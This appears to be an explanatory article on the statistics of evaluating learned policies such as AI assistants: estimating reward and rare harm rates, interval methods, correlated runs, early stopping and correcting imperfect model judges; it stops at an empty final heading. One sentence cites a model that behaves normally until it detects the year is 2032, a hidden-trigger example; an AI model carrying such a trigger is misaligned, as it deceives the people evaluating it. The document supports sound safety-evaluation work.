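# Estimating a learned policy's expected reward and harm from few evaluation runs

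## What is being estimated, and why harm takes more runs than reward

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action or output for a given input. Robot controllers, game-playing agents and language models all learn such rules through training. Their developers cannot determine how a finished system will behave just by inspecting it, so they have to run it and score the results. Policy evaluation uses statistics to estimate from these test runs how well the policy does on average and how often it causes harm. The number of test runs is usually tiny compared with the number of times the policy will act once people rely on it.

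Suppose an assistant built on a language model answers requests from the public. One run consists of a request and the assistant's complete answer. A judge, which may be a person, a set of rules or another model, gives each run two scores. The reward R, between 0 and 1, measures how useful the answer was. The harm H measures how much damage it did, and is 0 for a harmless answer. Harm can occur without ill will. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives the examples of users who ask for instructions on self-harm or the appropriate dose of a drug.

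The expected reward, E[R], is the average of R over all the runs the policy could produce in the case of interest, weighted by their probability. The harm rate, c, is the probability that a single run is harmful. The expected harm, E[H], is the average of H over all runs, counting harmless runs as zero. It equals c times the average severity of the harmful runs. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful and harmful answers have an average severity of 0.5, then E[H] is 0.00005. If every harmful answer has a severity of 1, the expected harm equals the harm rate. Expected harm is harder to estimate when severity varies.

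### Estimates and their errors

An estimator is a rule for turning recorded scores into a guess at the true value. The simplest is the average score over n runs. This is called direct sampling when the requests come from the distribution of interest.

Two evaluators who use the same estimator will get different results because they observe different runs. The estimator's bias is the difference between its average result, over all the evaluations that might have been carried out, and the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance of the results from their own average. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and is roughly how far a typical result falls from that average. The relative standard error is the standard error divided by the true value. A standard error of 0.01 is about 1% of an expected reward of 0.8, but 100 times a harm rate of 0.0001.

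In direct sampling, the average score over n independent runs is an unbiased estimate of the expected score. If each score has variance σ², the total has variance nσ², because the variances of independent scores add. Dividing the total by n divides its variance by n², so the average has variance σ²/n and standard error σ/√n. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many runs.

If an evaluator repeated an evaluation many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for language models as the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent scores approximately follow a bell curve, and the interval is unreliable when only two or three scores differ from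 zero. Treating related scores as independent can also make the interval too narrow. DROP, a reading benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and Miller found that the standard error was three times as large when the calculation accounted for questions that share a passage.

### A bounded average and a rare event

Expected reward can be estimated from relatively few runs because reward is bounded. Since R lies between 0 and 1, R² is never larger than R. If μ = E[R], the variance E[R²] − μ² is therefore at most μ − μ², which never exceeds 1/4. The standard error of the average reward over n runs is then at most 1/(2√n), or 0.025 after 400 runs and 0.016 after 1,000. This bound holds for any policy.

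Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee without assuming a bell curve. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) applies it to learned agents. If scores lie within a range of width a, the probability that the true average is more than ε above the measured one after n runs is at most exp(−2nε²/a²). With a = 1 and ε = 0.05, about 600 runs reduce this bound to 5%.

The harm rate is also the average of a bounded score, C, which is 1 for a harmful run and 0 otherwise. Its variance is c(1 − c), so the standard error after n runs is √(c(1 − c)/n), and for small c this is a very small number. The trouble appears on dividing by c. The relative standard error is

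√((1 − c)/(cn)),

and it grows without limit as harm becomes rarer. To bring it down to 20% takes about 25/c runs, or 25 million for a harm rate of one in a million. Another way to put it is that the evaluator has to wait for about 25 harmful answers, however long they take to turn up.

| Harm rate c | Standard error after 1,000 runs | Relative standard error after 1,000 runs | Chance that 1,000 runs show no harm | Runs for 20% relative standard error |
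|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.0095 | 9.5% | practically 0 | 225 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0031 | 31% | 0.004% | 2,475 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00032 | 316% | 90% | 250,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000032 | 3,162% | 99.9% | 25 million |

The column on seeing no harm is calculated from (1 − c)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−cn) when c is small. After 1/c runs, an evaluator still has a 37% chance of having seen no harm, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3/c runs. Uesato and colleagues write that the chance of seeing no failure is better than even after as many as 2/c runs, but their own limit formula gives e⁻², or about 14%. The chance is better than even only up to about 0.7/c runs.

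A simulated humanoid trained for about 300,000 episodes to stand fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, a tester sampling at random would need more episodes than the training had used. In the same experiments, researchers used direct sampling to try to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid. By the end of the evaluation, 36 had never failed, so the researchers could not rank those 36 from the data.

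Harm rates this low matter when a policy acts far more than a few thousand times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that users query language models billions of times a day. With a billion requests a day, a harm rate of one in a million means about a thousand harmful answers each day.

### What an error in each number costs

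Even a standard error as small as 0.000032 should be divided by c, because people weigh a harmful answer more heavily than a useless one. The risk tolerance τ expresses this weighting. If one harmful answer cancels the good of a million perfect ones, then τ = 0.000001, and the payoff of a run is R − C/τ. The formula comes from an Alignment Forum post, *online learning 2 bandit learning with catastrophes*, which sets out an idea of Jessica Taylor's and models a learner choosing among options, some of them catastrophic. Its sequel, *online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes*, allows a τ as small as 10⁻²⁰.

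The expected payoff is E[R] − c/τ. An error of one in a million in c shifts the payoff by 1, the full difference in reward between a useless assistant and a perfect one. Suppose the assistant has an expected reward of 0.8 and a harm rate of one in a million. Its true payoff is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so it does more damage than good. An evaluator who runs it 1,000 times will almost certainly see no harm and will report a payoff near 0.8, with an apparent standard error of at most 0.016. The real standard error, including the harm term, is about 32. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 400 million runs.

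Bounds that use only the range of the payoff require even more runs. The range is now about 1/τ wide, and the number of runs in Hoeffding's inequality grows with its square, here a factor of 10¹². This overstates the number needed for a policy that is already fairly safe. The variance of the harm term is about c/τ², so if c is close to τ, the number of runs needed grows as 1/τ, a factor of a million. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car maker. If one accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving, a car that crashes more than once in 100 million miles should stay off the road, and it takes at least 100 million miles of test driving to be reasonably confident that a car crashes less often than that.

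### Three sources of randomness

Whether a run ends up in the harmful column depends on which request came in, which answer the policy happened to give, and how the judge happened to label that answer. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first of these data noise and the second prediction noise, and their variances add. The judge contributes a further term. With m requests, K answers to each and L labels for each answer, the variance of the overall average is

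V(request)/m + V(answer)/(mK) + V(label)/(mKL).

Extra answers and extra labels don't reduce the first term. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. A second answer to every question then cuts the variance by a third, and adding more answers can cut it by at most two thirds in total.

The effect can be large when harm is rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is of a risky kind that draws a harmful answer a tenth of the time, and all other requests are safe, so that c is one in 10,000. An evaluator who puts 100,000 different requests to the assistant will see about ten harmful answers, which gives an estimate of c with a relative standard error of 32%. A second evaluator also collects 100,000 answers, but does so by putting 100 requests to the assistant 1,000 times each. There is a 90% chance that none of the 100 requests is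 risky, in which case every answer is harmless. If exactly one is risky, the estimate is about ten times too high. The relative standard error of this second estimate is about 320%. The evaluator could easily miss this, because repeating the test on the same 100 requests would give nearly the same result each time. Wang makes the general point that reruns on a fixed set of questions measure prediction noise but not data noise.

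Evaluators can partly choose which sources of variation an estimate averages over. Angell and colleagues fix one request and ask how often the model's answers to it are harmful. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study models that always give their most probable output, so only the input varies. In the humanoid tests, the failure rate averages over the starting pose, which the tester can set, and the randomness of the agent and its surroundings, which the tester can neither set nor observe.

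Miller advises against removing the second source by making the assistant always pick its most likely next word, since this changes the behaviour being tested. For harm, the change can be large. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When it always picked the most likely next word, its answer was harmful for 1.6% of them. When they instead sampled 10,000 answers per request in the normal way, 74.0% of the requests got at least one answer that their judge marked as harmful.

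That last figure depends heavily on the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would, through these errors alone, mark about 63% of requests as having drawn a harmful answer. Model judges are also inconsistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variance in a model judge's scores to noise within the same question. *CyclicJudge* (2026) finds that, for all five models it compares, the choice of judge accounts for more variance than differences between answers to the same prompt. Both papers study graded scores, and yes-or-no labels for harm may be steadier.

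Averaging over more runs removes only the measurement error that varies at random. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes things an evaluator samples repeatedly, such as questions and rewordings of the prompt, from things fixed for the whole evaluation, such as the scoring method. Errors from the fixed choices are bias, because more runs don't reduce them. If a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers and the true harm rate is one in a million, the estimate settles near one in 1,000, and more runs only narrow the interval around that wrong number.

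### What the evaluator has access to

Direct sampling only requires an evaluator to send the model inputs and score its outputs. Every method that needs fewer runs than direct sampling's 1/c requires more access to the model. A company can do anything with its own model, but outsiders have only the access the company grants them, which varies a good deal. For example, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access like that of its own employees.

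An evaluator who can only run the policy can choose which inputs to try and count the outcomes. Choosing inputs helps if the evaluator can guess which ones cause failures.

An evaluator who can read the policy's output probabilities learns more than one who sees only its answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying these along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. For questions that the model answers in one token, Miller shows that an evaluator can compute the expected score directly from the probabilities, which removes the noise from sampling answers. For longer answers, Angell and colleagues sample from a different, more harmful model and use the probabilities to correct for the difference.

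Some evaluators can also start the policy from the middle of a run, by restoring a saved simulator state or giving an assistant a half-written answer to finish. This lets them concentrate on runs that have already begun to go wrong. One of Angell and colleagues' sampling schemes depends on this ability, because an altered model writes the opening of the answer and the original model writes the rest.

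The deepest kind of access is to the policy's weights and activations. Angell and colleagues need this too, since they make their more harmful model by adding a vector to the original's activations. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* looks for ways to estimate the probability of a disaster without evaluating the network's behaviour on concrete inputs. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, argues that such methods are more promising than those that treat the policy as a black box, and gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

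## Running the policy and counting: intervals for small samples

An evaluator who can only run a policy can reliably bound its expected reward and harm rate by counting outcomes. Before the first run, the evaluator decides which distribution the inputs will come from, how many runs to make and what, if anything, would end the evaluation early. They then run the policy, score every run and compute an interval.

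Suppose the evaluator draws 50 requests at random from those the public sends to an assistant and collects one answer to each. The judge, assumed to make no mistakes, marks 45 answers as successes with a reward of 1 and five as failures with a reward of 0. None of the 50 answers is harmful.

Fixing the number of runs in advance matters because an evaluator who can start again can repeat the evaluation until the result looks good. If the true harm rate is 5.8%, a batch of 50 runs contains no harm about 5% of the time. An evaluator who discards every batch that contains harm, and tries up to ten batches, gets a harm-free batch 40% of the time.

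### Intervals for an average reward

For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's one-sided bound is exp(−2nε²). Doubling it to cover errors in both directions, setting it equal to δ and solving for ε gives the half-width

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

With 50 runs and δ = 0.05, the half-width is √(3.69/100), or 0.19. The interval for the expected reward is therefore 0.90 ± 0.19, or 0.71 to 1, since no reward exceeds 1. It is wide because the inequality allows for a variance of 0.25, the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1, whereas scores of 0 and 1 that average 0.9 have a variance of only 0.09.

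The empirical Bernstein interval uses the variance of the observed scores instead. It goes back to Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, and the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) states it with its constants. If v is the sample variance, the true mean exceeds the measured average by more than

√(2v ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

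with probability at most δ, and the same holds on the other side. For a two-sided 95% interval, the evaluator sets δ to 0.025 on each side. The first term then comes to 0.13 for the 50 runs and the second to 0.21, so the half-width is 0.34, much worse than Hoeffding's. The second term is the price of having to estimate the variance, and it shrinks quickly. At a success rate of 90% the empirical Bernstein interval becomes the narrower of the two after about 500 runs, and after 5,000 runs its half-width is 0.015 against 0.019.

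Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, get tighter intervals by imagining a gambler. For each candidate value m of the true mean, the gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on whether the next score X will be above or below m. After n runs the wealth is

W(m) = (1 + λ₁(X₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Xₙ − m)),

where the gambler chooses the size of each bet, λ, before seeing the score. If m really is the mean, every bet is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. The evaluator can therefore discard every m at which the gambler has turned 1 into 20, and the values that remain form a 95% interval.

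With m = 0.75 and a bet of λ = 1 on every run, each success multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.25 and each failure by 0.25. After 45 successes and five failures, the wealth is about 22, so the evaluator can discard 0.75. At m = 0.76, the wealth is only about 13, so the evaluator keeps 0.76. The lower limit is therefore about 0.75, compared with 0.73 from the one-sided version of Hoeffding's bound.

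The advantage of betting grows when scores vary little. If the judge had given graded scores and all 50 had been 0.9, the same bets would have raised the lower limit to 0.84, while Hoeffding's would still be 0.73. The interval's width depends heavily on how well the gambler bets, and Waudby-Smith and Ramdas develop strategies that adapt to the variance and asymmetry of the scores. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that Hoeffding's and Bernstein's intervals are special cases of betting.

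### Intervals for a count, and the rule of three

These intervals work for any scores between 0 and 1. When every score is either 0 or 1, the number of successes follows the binomial distribution and the evaluator can do better. For 45 successes in 50 runs, the lower limit of the Clopper-Pearson interval is the success rate at which 45 or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which 45 or fewer successes would be equally rare. The resulting interval is 0.78 to 0.97. The method guarantees coverage of at least 95% at any sample size.

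A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution over the success rates considered plausible before the test. With a uniform prior, 45 successes and five failures give a beta distribution with parameters 46 and 6, and its middle 95% runs from 0.79 to 0.96. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this range, which is a stronger claim than a confidence interval supports.

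For harm, only the upper limit matters. The highest harm rate compatible with 50 clean runs at the 95% level solves (1 − c)⁵⁰ = 0.05, which gives c = 5.8%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − c) is about −c, the limit after n clean runs is roughly 3/n, or 6% here. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand as the seminal discussion. The 1983 paper's main message was that seeing no events does not make the risk zero. If severity is scored from 0 to 1, expected harm can't exceed the harm rate, so the 5.8% limit applies to it too.

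After 3,000 runs with no harmful answers, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful answers is one in 1,000. At a billion requests a day, that rate would mean a million harmful answers. After 3 million runs with none, the limit is one in a million. A single harmful answer among the 3 million would raise it to about 1.6 in a million.

Clean runs also do little to distinguish between two low harm rates. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench safety benchmark, is 0.77 times as probable at a harm rate of one in 1,000 as at one in 2,000, so it hardly changes the odds between the two rates. Fifty clean runs are about as weak at distinguishing 1% from 0.5%. But Kaur argues against dismissing clean results altogether, because at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger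 evidence of safety than one harmful answer is of danger.

A Bayesian prior can make the limit on harm much lower than the runs justify. With a uniform prior, the 95% limit after 50 clean runs is 5.7%, almost the same as Clopper-Pearson. With a beta prior with parameters 1 and 999, which has a mean harm rate of one in 1,000, the limit is 0.30% before any run and 0.29% after 50 clean ones, so the low limit comes almost entirely from the prior.

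### The dispute over normal error bars

Many evaluations of language models instead use Miller's normal approximation, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This gives an interval of 0.82 to 0.98 for the 45 successes and a zero-width interval at 0 for harm.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) because many newer benchmarks have only tens or hundreds of questions. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 evaluations at each rate for each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% CLT intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed scores, also fell short of 95% coverage.

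Some cases are worse than this average. When a policy's true success rate is 90%, the normal interval from 50 runs contains that rate only 88% of the time, as calculated from the binomial distribution.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian or Wilson intervals. The Wilson interval keeps every rate θ for which the observed average lies within 1.96√(θ(1 − θ)/n) of θ. It calculates the variance from each candidate rate, so the variance doesn't vanish when the observed count is zero. The interval's coverage in the same case is 97%.

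| Method | 95% interval for the success rate, 45 of 50 | One-sided 95% upper limit on the harm rate, 0 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.71 to 1 | 17% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.56 to 1 | 18% |
| Normal approximation | 0.82 to 0.98 | 0% |
| Wilson | 0.79 to 0.96 | 5.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.78 to 0.97 | 5.8% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.79 to 0.96 | 5.7% |

The simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian interval, because the true rates came from the uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues reran it with other distributions and found that the Bayesian interval's coverage was still generally at least as high as the normal interval's. They also concede that the normal approximation is usually good enough when its assumptions hold, and decline to name a sample size at which it becomes safe. Their disagreement with Miller is therefore mostly about which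 method should be the default, and the Bayesian one takes almost no extra effort.

Later work mostly rejects the normal approximation too, but disagrees about what should replace it. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes Wilson intervals for software agents with as few as three runs. That looks optimistic, because *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) finds that Wilson's coverage can fall to 89%, with 11 runs and a true rate of 95%. That paper recommends the closely related Agresti-Coull interval, whose coverage never fell below 92.5%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends Wilson for a single success rate, advises strongly against the bootstrap below 100 items, and reports no statistics below 15.

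For harm, Clopper-Pearson is the safer choice. Wilson's limit of 5.1% is a little too low, because at a true harm rate of 5.2%, 50 runs would still show no harm 7% of the time. The boundary of a few hundred items doesn't apply to harm, because what matters is the number of harmful runs observed. Even 10,000 runs often show no harm when the harm rate is one in 10,000, and the normal interval then has zero width.

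### Repeated tries on the same question

All of these intervals assume independent runs. Suppose the evaluator had instead made the 50 runs by putting ten requests to the assistant five times each. The extra answers average out the variance within requests, V(answer), but not the variance between them, V(request). If each request i has its own chance of success xᵢ, then V(request) is the variance of the xᵢ, and V(answer) is the average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ). Let ρ be the share of V(request) in the sum of the two. With m requests and K answers to each, the variance of the average equals that of mK independent runs multiplied by

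1 + (K − 1)ρ,

which survey statisticians call the design effect.

In Miller's example, where chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, V(request) is 1/12 and V(answer) is 1/6, so ρ is one third. With five tries per request, the design effect is 2.33, and the 50 runs give about as much information as 21 independent ones. For harm, ρ can be higher. If some requests always draw a harmful answer and the others never do, ρ is 1, the 50 runs are equivalent to only ten independent ones, and the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 5.8% to 26%.

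Different questions from a common source cause the same problem. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on school problems generated from templates. The score varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw to the next with 100 problems from 100 templates, but by 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. Intervals that treated the problems as independent stayed just as narrow, and their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), language models play repeated games. Intervals for individual models that allowed for shared prompts were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals.

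Miller addresses this by calculating standard errors from whole groups of questions, but the method needs many groups. Qiu tried the equivalent bootstrap, which resamples whole templates, and got 85% coverage with ten templates. On programming tasks taken from a single code repository, coverage was zero, because one repository contains no information about how repositories differ. Estimating ρ from other data beforehand and multiplying the interval's width by the square root of the design effect brought coverage for single-try scores back to between 93% and 98%.

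Repeated tries are still useful for measuring how consistent a policy is. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, asking each question six times. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but the estimated probability of answering all four variants correctly four times in a row, 16 answers in all, averaged only 85.8%. If a model gets a question right on five of six tries, its single-try score is 83%, but only a third of the possible sets of four tries contain no mistake.

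The five models average about 97% on single tries. If their errors were independent, 16 answers would all be right only about 60% of the time, which is much lower than the observed figure. The difference arises because mistakes are concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall from perfect consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

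The variants, however, behaved almost like separate questions. Failing one only weakly predicted failing the others (the correlation within families was 0.09 to 0.20 for the top 12 models). In Qiu's experiment, by contrast, templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance. How much a reworded question adds depends on the model and the test, so the evaluator has to measure it. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so their failure rates don't apply to ordinary requests.

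### Comparing two policies on the same inputs

Question difficulty is a nuisance when measuring one policy, but it partly cancels out when two policies answer the same questions. The variance of the difference between their average scores is

(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B))/n,

and the covariance is positive if both policies tend to struggle with the same questions.

Suppose an older assistant answers the same 50 requests and succeeds on 40. It fails on the five that the new assistant failed and on five more. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated gives a difference of 0.10 ± 0.14, so either assistant could be better. The paired normal interval is 0.10 ± 0.08, which seems to show that the new assistant is better.

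But all the evidence now comes from five requests. If the assistants were equally good, each request would be as likely to favour one as the other, and all five would favour the same assistant one time in 16. That is about 6%, which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. The Bonett-Price interval corrects for small numbers by adding one to each of the two counts of disagreements. Here it runs from almost exactly zero to 0.19. In Arawjo's simulations, this interval had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives than the Bayesian paired method of Bowyer and colleagues, which got worse beyond about 125 items.

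Pairing also makes it more useful to sample several answers per question. Wang finds that when the questions are shared, the randomness of the answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test would usually detect from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. Detecting a difference of three points takes about 970 questions, even with no randomness in the answers.

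### Stopping early

When runs are expensive, an evaluator will want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. As *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the number of runs was chosen beforehand. Each time the evaluator checks the results, there is another chance that the interval misses the true value. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each run, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value, so the evaluator can stop at any point and for any reason.

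*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple way to spread the permitted error δ over all possible stopping times. After run n, it uses Hoeffding's half-width with δ replaced by 6δ/(π²n²), which sums to δ over all n. At 50 runs, the half-width is 0.35 instead of 0.19.

The betting method can avoid this penalty, because its guarantee already covers the gambler's wealth at every moment. The lower limit of 0.75 from the fixed bets holds whenever the evaluator stops. For harm, the largest possible bet stakes all the wealth on each run being clean. At a candidate harm rate c, every clean run multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − c), so the wealth after n clean runs reaches 20 exactly when (1 − c)ⁿ falls to 0.05. This is the Clopper-Pearson limit again, so an evaluator who checks the results after every run can still report an upper limit of 5.8% after 50 clean runs. The first harmful run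 reduces the wealth to zero and the limit can't improve after that, so an evaluator who expects some harm should plan on smaller bets.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes the Bayesian view that the stopping rule doesn't matter, because the conclusion depends only on the prior and the data. This holds only if the questions come in random order and the model doesn't change during the test. The resulting intervals also aren't guaranteed to have 95% coverage at every possible true rate.

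Early stopping can save work in robot experiments, where someone has to set up and calibrate the hardware and trials usually arrive one at a time. *AnyRank* (2026), which ranks several robot policies, notes that hardware budgets often allow too few trials for the approximations that robotics papers rely on.

A simple sequential comparison runs two policies in turn and ignores the pairs of trials in which both succeed or both fail. If the policies are equally good, each remaining pair is a fair coin toss. A gambler who always bets half of their current wealth on the new policy multiplies that wealth by 1.5 after a win and by 0.5 after a loss. The evaluator declares the new policy better once the wealth has grown 20-fold, which happens after eight straight wins, or after 11 wins and two losses. A one-sided test with the number of deciding pairs fixed beforehand would need only five straight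 wins, so being able to stop at any time requires more deciding pairs when the result is clear from the start.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces STEP, a sequential test designed to reach a decision in close to the fewest trials possible within a set budget. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to partial-credit scores, such as how much of a task the robot completed. Using results from an earlier robot study, it finds that stopping early saves 25% to 35% of the simulated trials, or about 500 to 700. Scoring partial credit can save more, because two policies that both fail a task may still differ in how far they got.

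## Making a few trusted labels go further

The intervals so far assume that the judge makes no mistakes. The most reliable judges are usually trained people, who are slow and expensive. An evaluator may collect a million answers from an assistant but only be able to afford expert labels for 10,000. A language model can label the rest cheaply, but it will get some wrong.

### Correcting a cheap judge

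Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful. A model judge catches 90% of the harmful answers (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Among a million answers, 100 are harmful, and the judge flags 90 of them along with about 1,000 harmless ones. About 92% of its flags are therefore false, and it flags answers at about 11 times the true harm rate.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. They find that when violations are rare, false positives distort the estimate much more than misses do, because missing 10% of violations lowers it by only 10%, while false positives can multiply it. They therefore write the judge's instructions mainly to limit false positives.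 They add that experts usually find borderline material in the false positives that remain.

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can undo the bias. The flags come from both harmful and harmless answers, so

flagged rate = sensitivity × c + false-positive rate × (1 − c).

Solving for c gives

c = (flagged rate − false-positive rate)/(sensitivity − false-positive rate).

In the example, this is (0.00109 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 0.0001, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and gives a confidence interval that allows for error in all three measured rates.

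When harm is much rarer than false positives, the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either one causes a large error in the result. Suppose an expert checks 1,000 harmless answers to measure the false-positive rate, and the judge flags one of them on average. There is a 37% chance that it flagged none, which makes the corrected harm rate 12 times too high, and a 26% chance that it flagged two or more, which makes the corrected rate negative. Reducing the relative standard error to 20% would take about 3 million checked answers, whereas simply counting harmful answers from expert labels, without a judge, would take 250,000. For rare harm, the correction can beat plain counting only if the false-positive rate is lower than the harm rate.

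Some evaluators replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this with a classifier that flags pairs from different reviewers as similar. The classifier's measured false-positive rate is 3.2%, so any flagged rate below that becomes zero. But the 3.2% comes from three errors in 94 pairs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. An estimate of zero is therefore not evidence that similar pairs are absent, though the paper's confidence intervals do allow for this uncertainty.

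Even for common outcomes, the judge has to be accurate. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers must be more than about 85% accurate before a fixed number of human labels is better used to measure its errors than to count outcomes directly. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

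### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two kinds of label in a simpler way, which survey statisticians already knew as the difference estimator. Let f be the judge's score for a run and Y the trusted score. The judge scores N runs. An expert and the judge both score another n runs, drawn at random from the same distribution. The estimate is

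(average of f over the N runs) + (average of Y − f over the n runs).

The first average has expected value E[f] and the second has E[Y] − E[f], so their sum is an unbiased estimate of E[Y] however bad the judge is. The two groups of runs are independent, so the variance is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

For example, suppose 20% of an assistant's answers fail to help the user, and the judge agrees with experts 95% of the time. The judge marks 21% of 10,000 answers as failures. Among 100 answers that an expert also labels, the judge wrongly marks three as failures and misses two actual failures. The average of Y − f is −0.01, so the estimate is 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20, or 20%.

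The difference Y − f is zero for 95% of answers and 1 or −1 for the others, so its variance is about 0.05. The variance of the estimate is then 0.17/10,000 + 0.05/100, and the standard error is 0.023. The 100 expert labels alone would give a standard error of 0.040, and reaching 0.023 with expert labels alone would take about 310 of them. Almost all the variance comes from the second term, so more judge labels would barely reduce it.

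An inaccurate judge can make this estimate worse than the expert labels alone. In the example with one harmful answer in 10,000, nearly every disagreement is a false positive, and Var(Y − f) is ten times Var(Y). Later versions of the method therefore scale the judge's scores by a number λ:

(average of Y over the n runs) + λ × (average of f over the N runs − average of f over the n runs).

Here f acts as a control variate, a quantity that varies along with Y and whose average the evaluator knows more accurately. If the judge's average over the n labelled runs is higher than over the N others, the labelled runs probably also have too many failures, and the second term lowers the estimate. Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge, and λ = 1 gives the original method. The variance is smallest at λ = Cov(Y, f)/((1 + n/N)Var(f)). When N is much larger than n, this leaves a variance of about

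(1 − ρ²)Var(Y)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between Y and f. As Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, point out, ρ² is therefore the share of human labels that the judge saves. They study comparisons between translation systems, for which Y and f are the differences between two systems' scores on the same text. Even a metric that tends to disagree with people can save labels, because λ can be negative.

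In the example with a 20% failure rate, ρ² is 0.71, and 100 labels with the best λ give about the same precision as 340 labels alone. In the harm example, ρ² is only 0.07, so the judge reduces the number of expert labels needed by 7%, even though it catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags only one harmless answer in 1,000.

The correction can also fail without warning. With 100 expert labels and a harm rate of one in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that the expert and the judge agree on every labelled answer. The correction and its apparent variance are then both zero. If the judge has also scored 10,000 other answers, a typical 95% interval from the original method runs from 0.04% to 0.17%, well above the true rate of 0.01%. By the rule of three, finding no disagreements in 100 labels is compatible with a disagreement rate as high as 3%.

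### Tests on chatbots and robots

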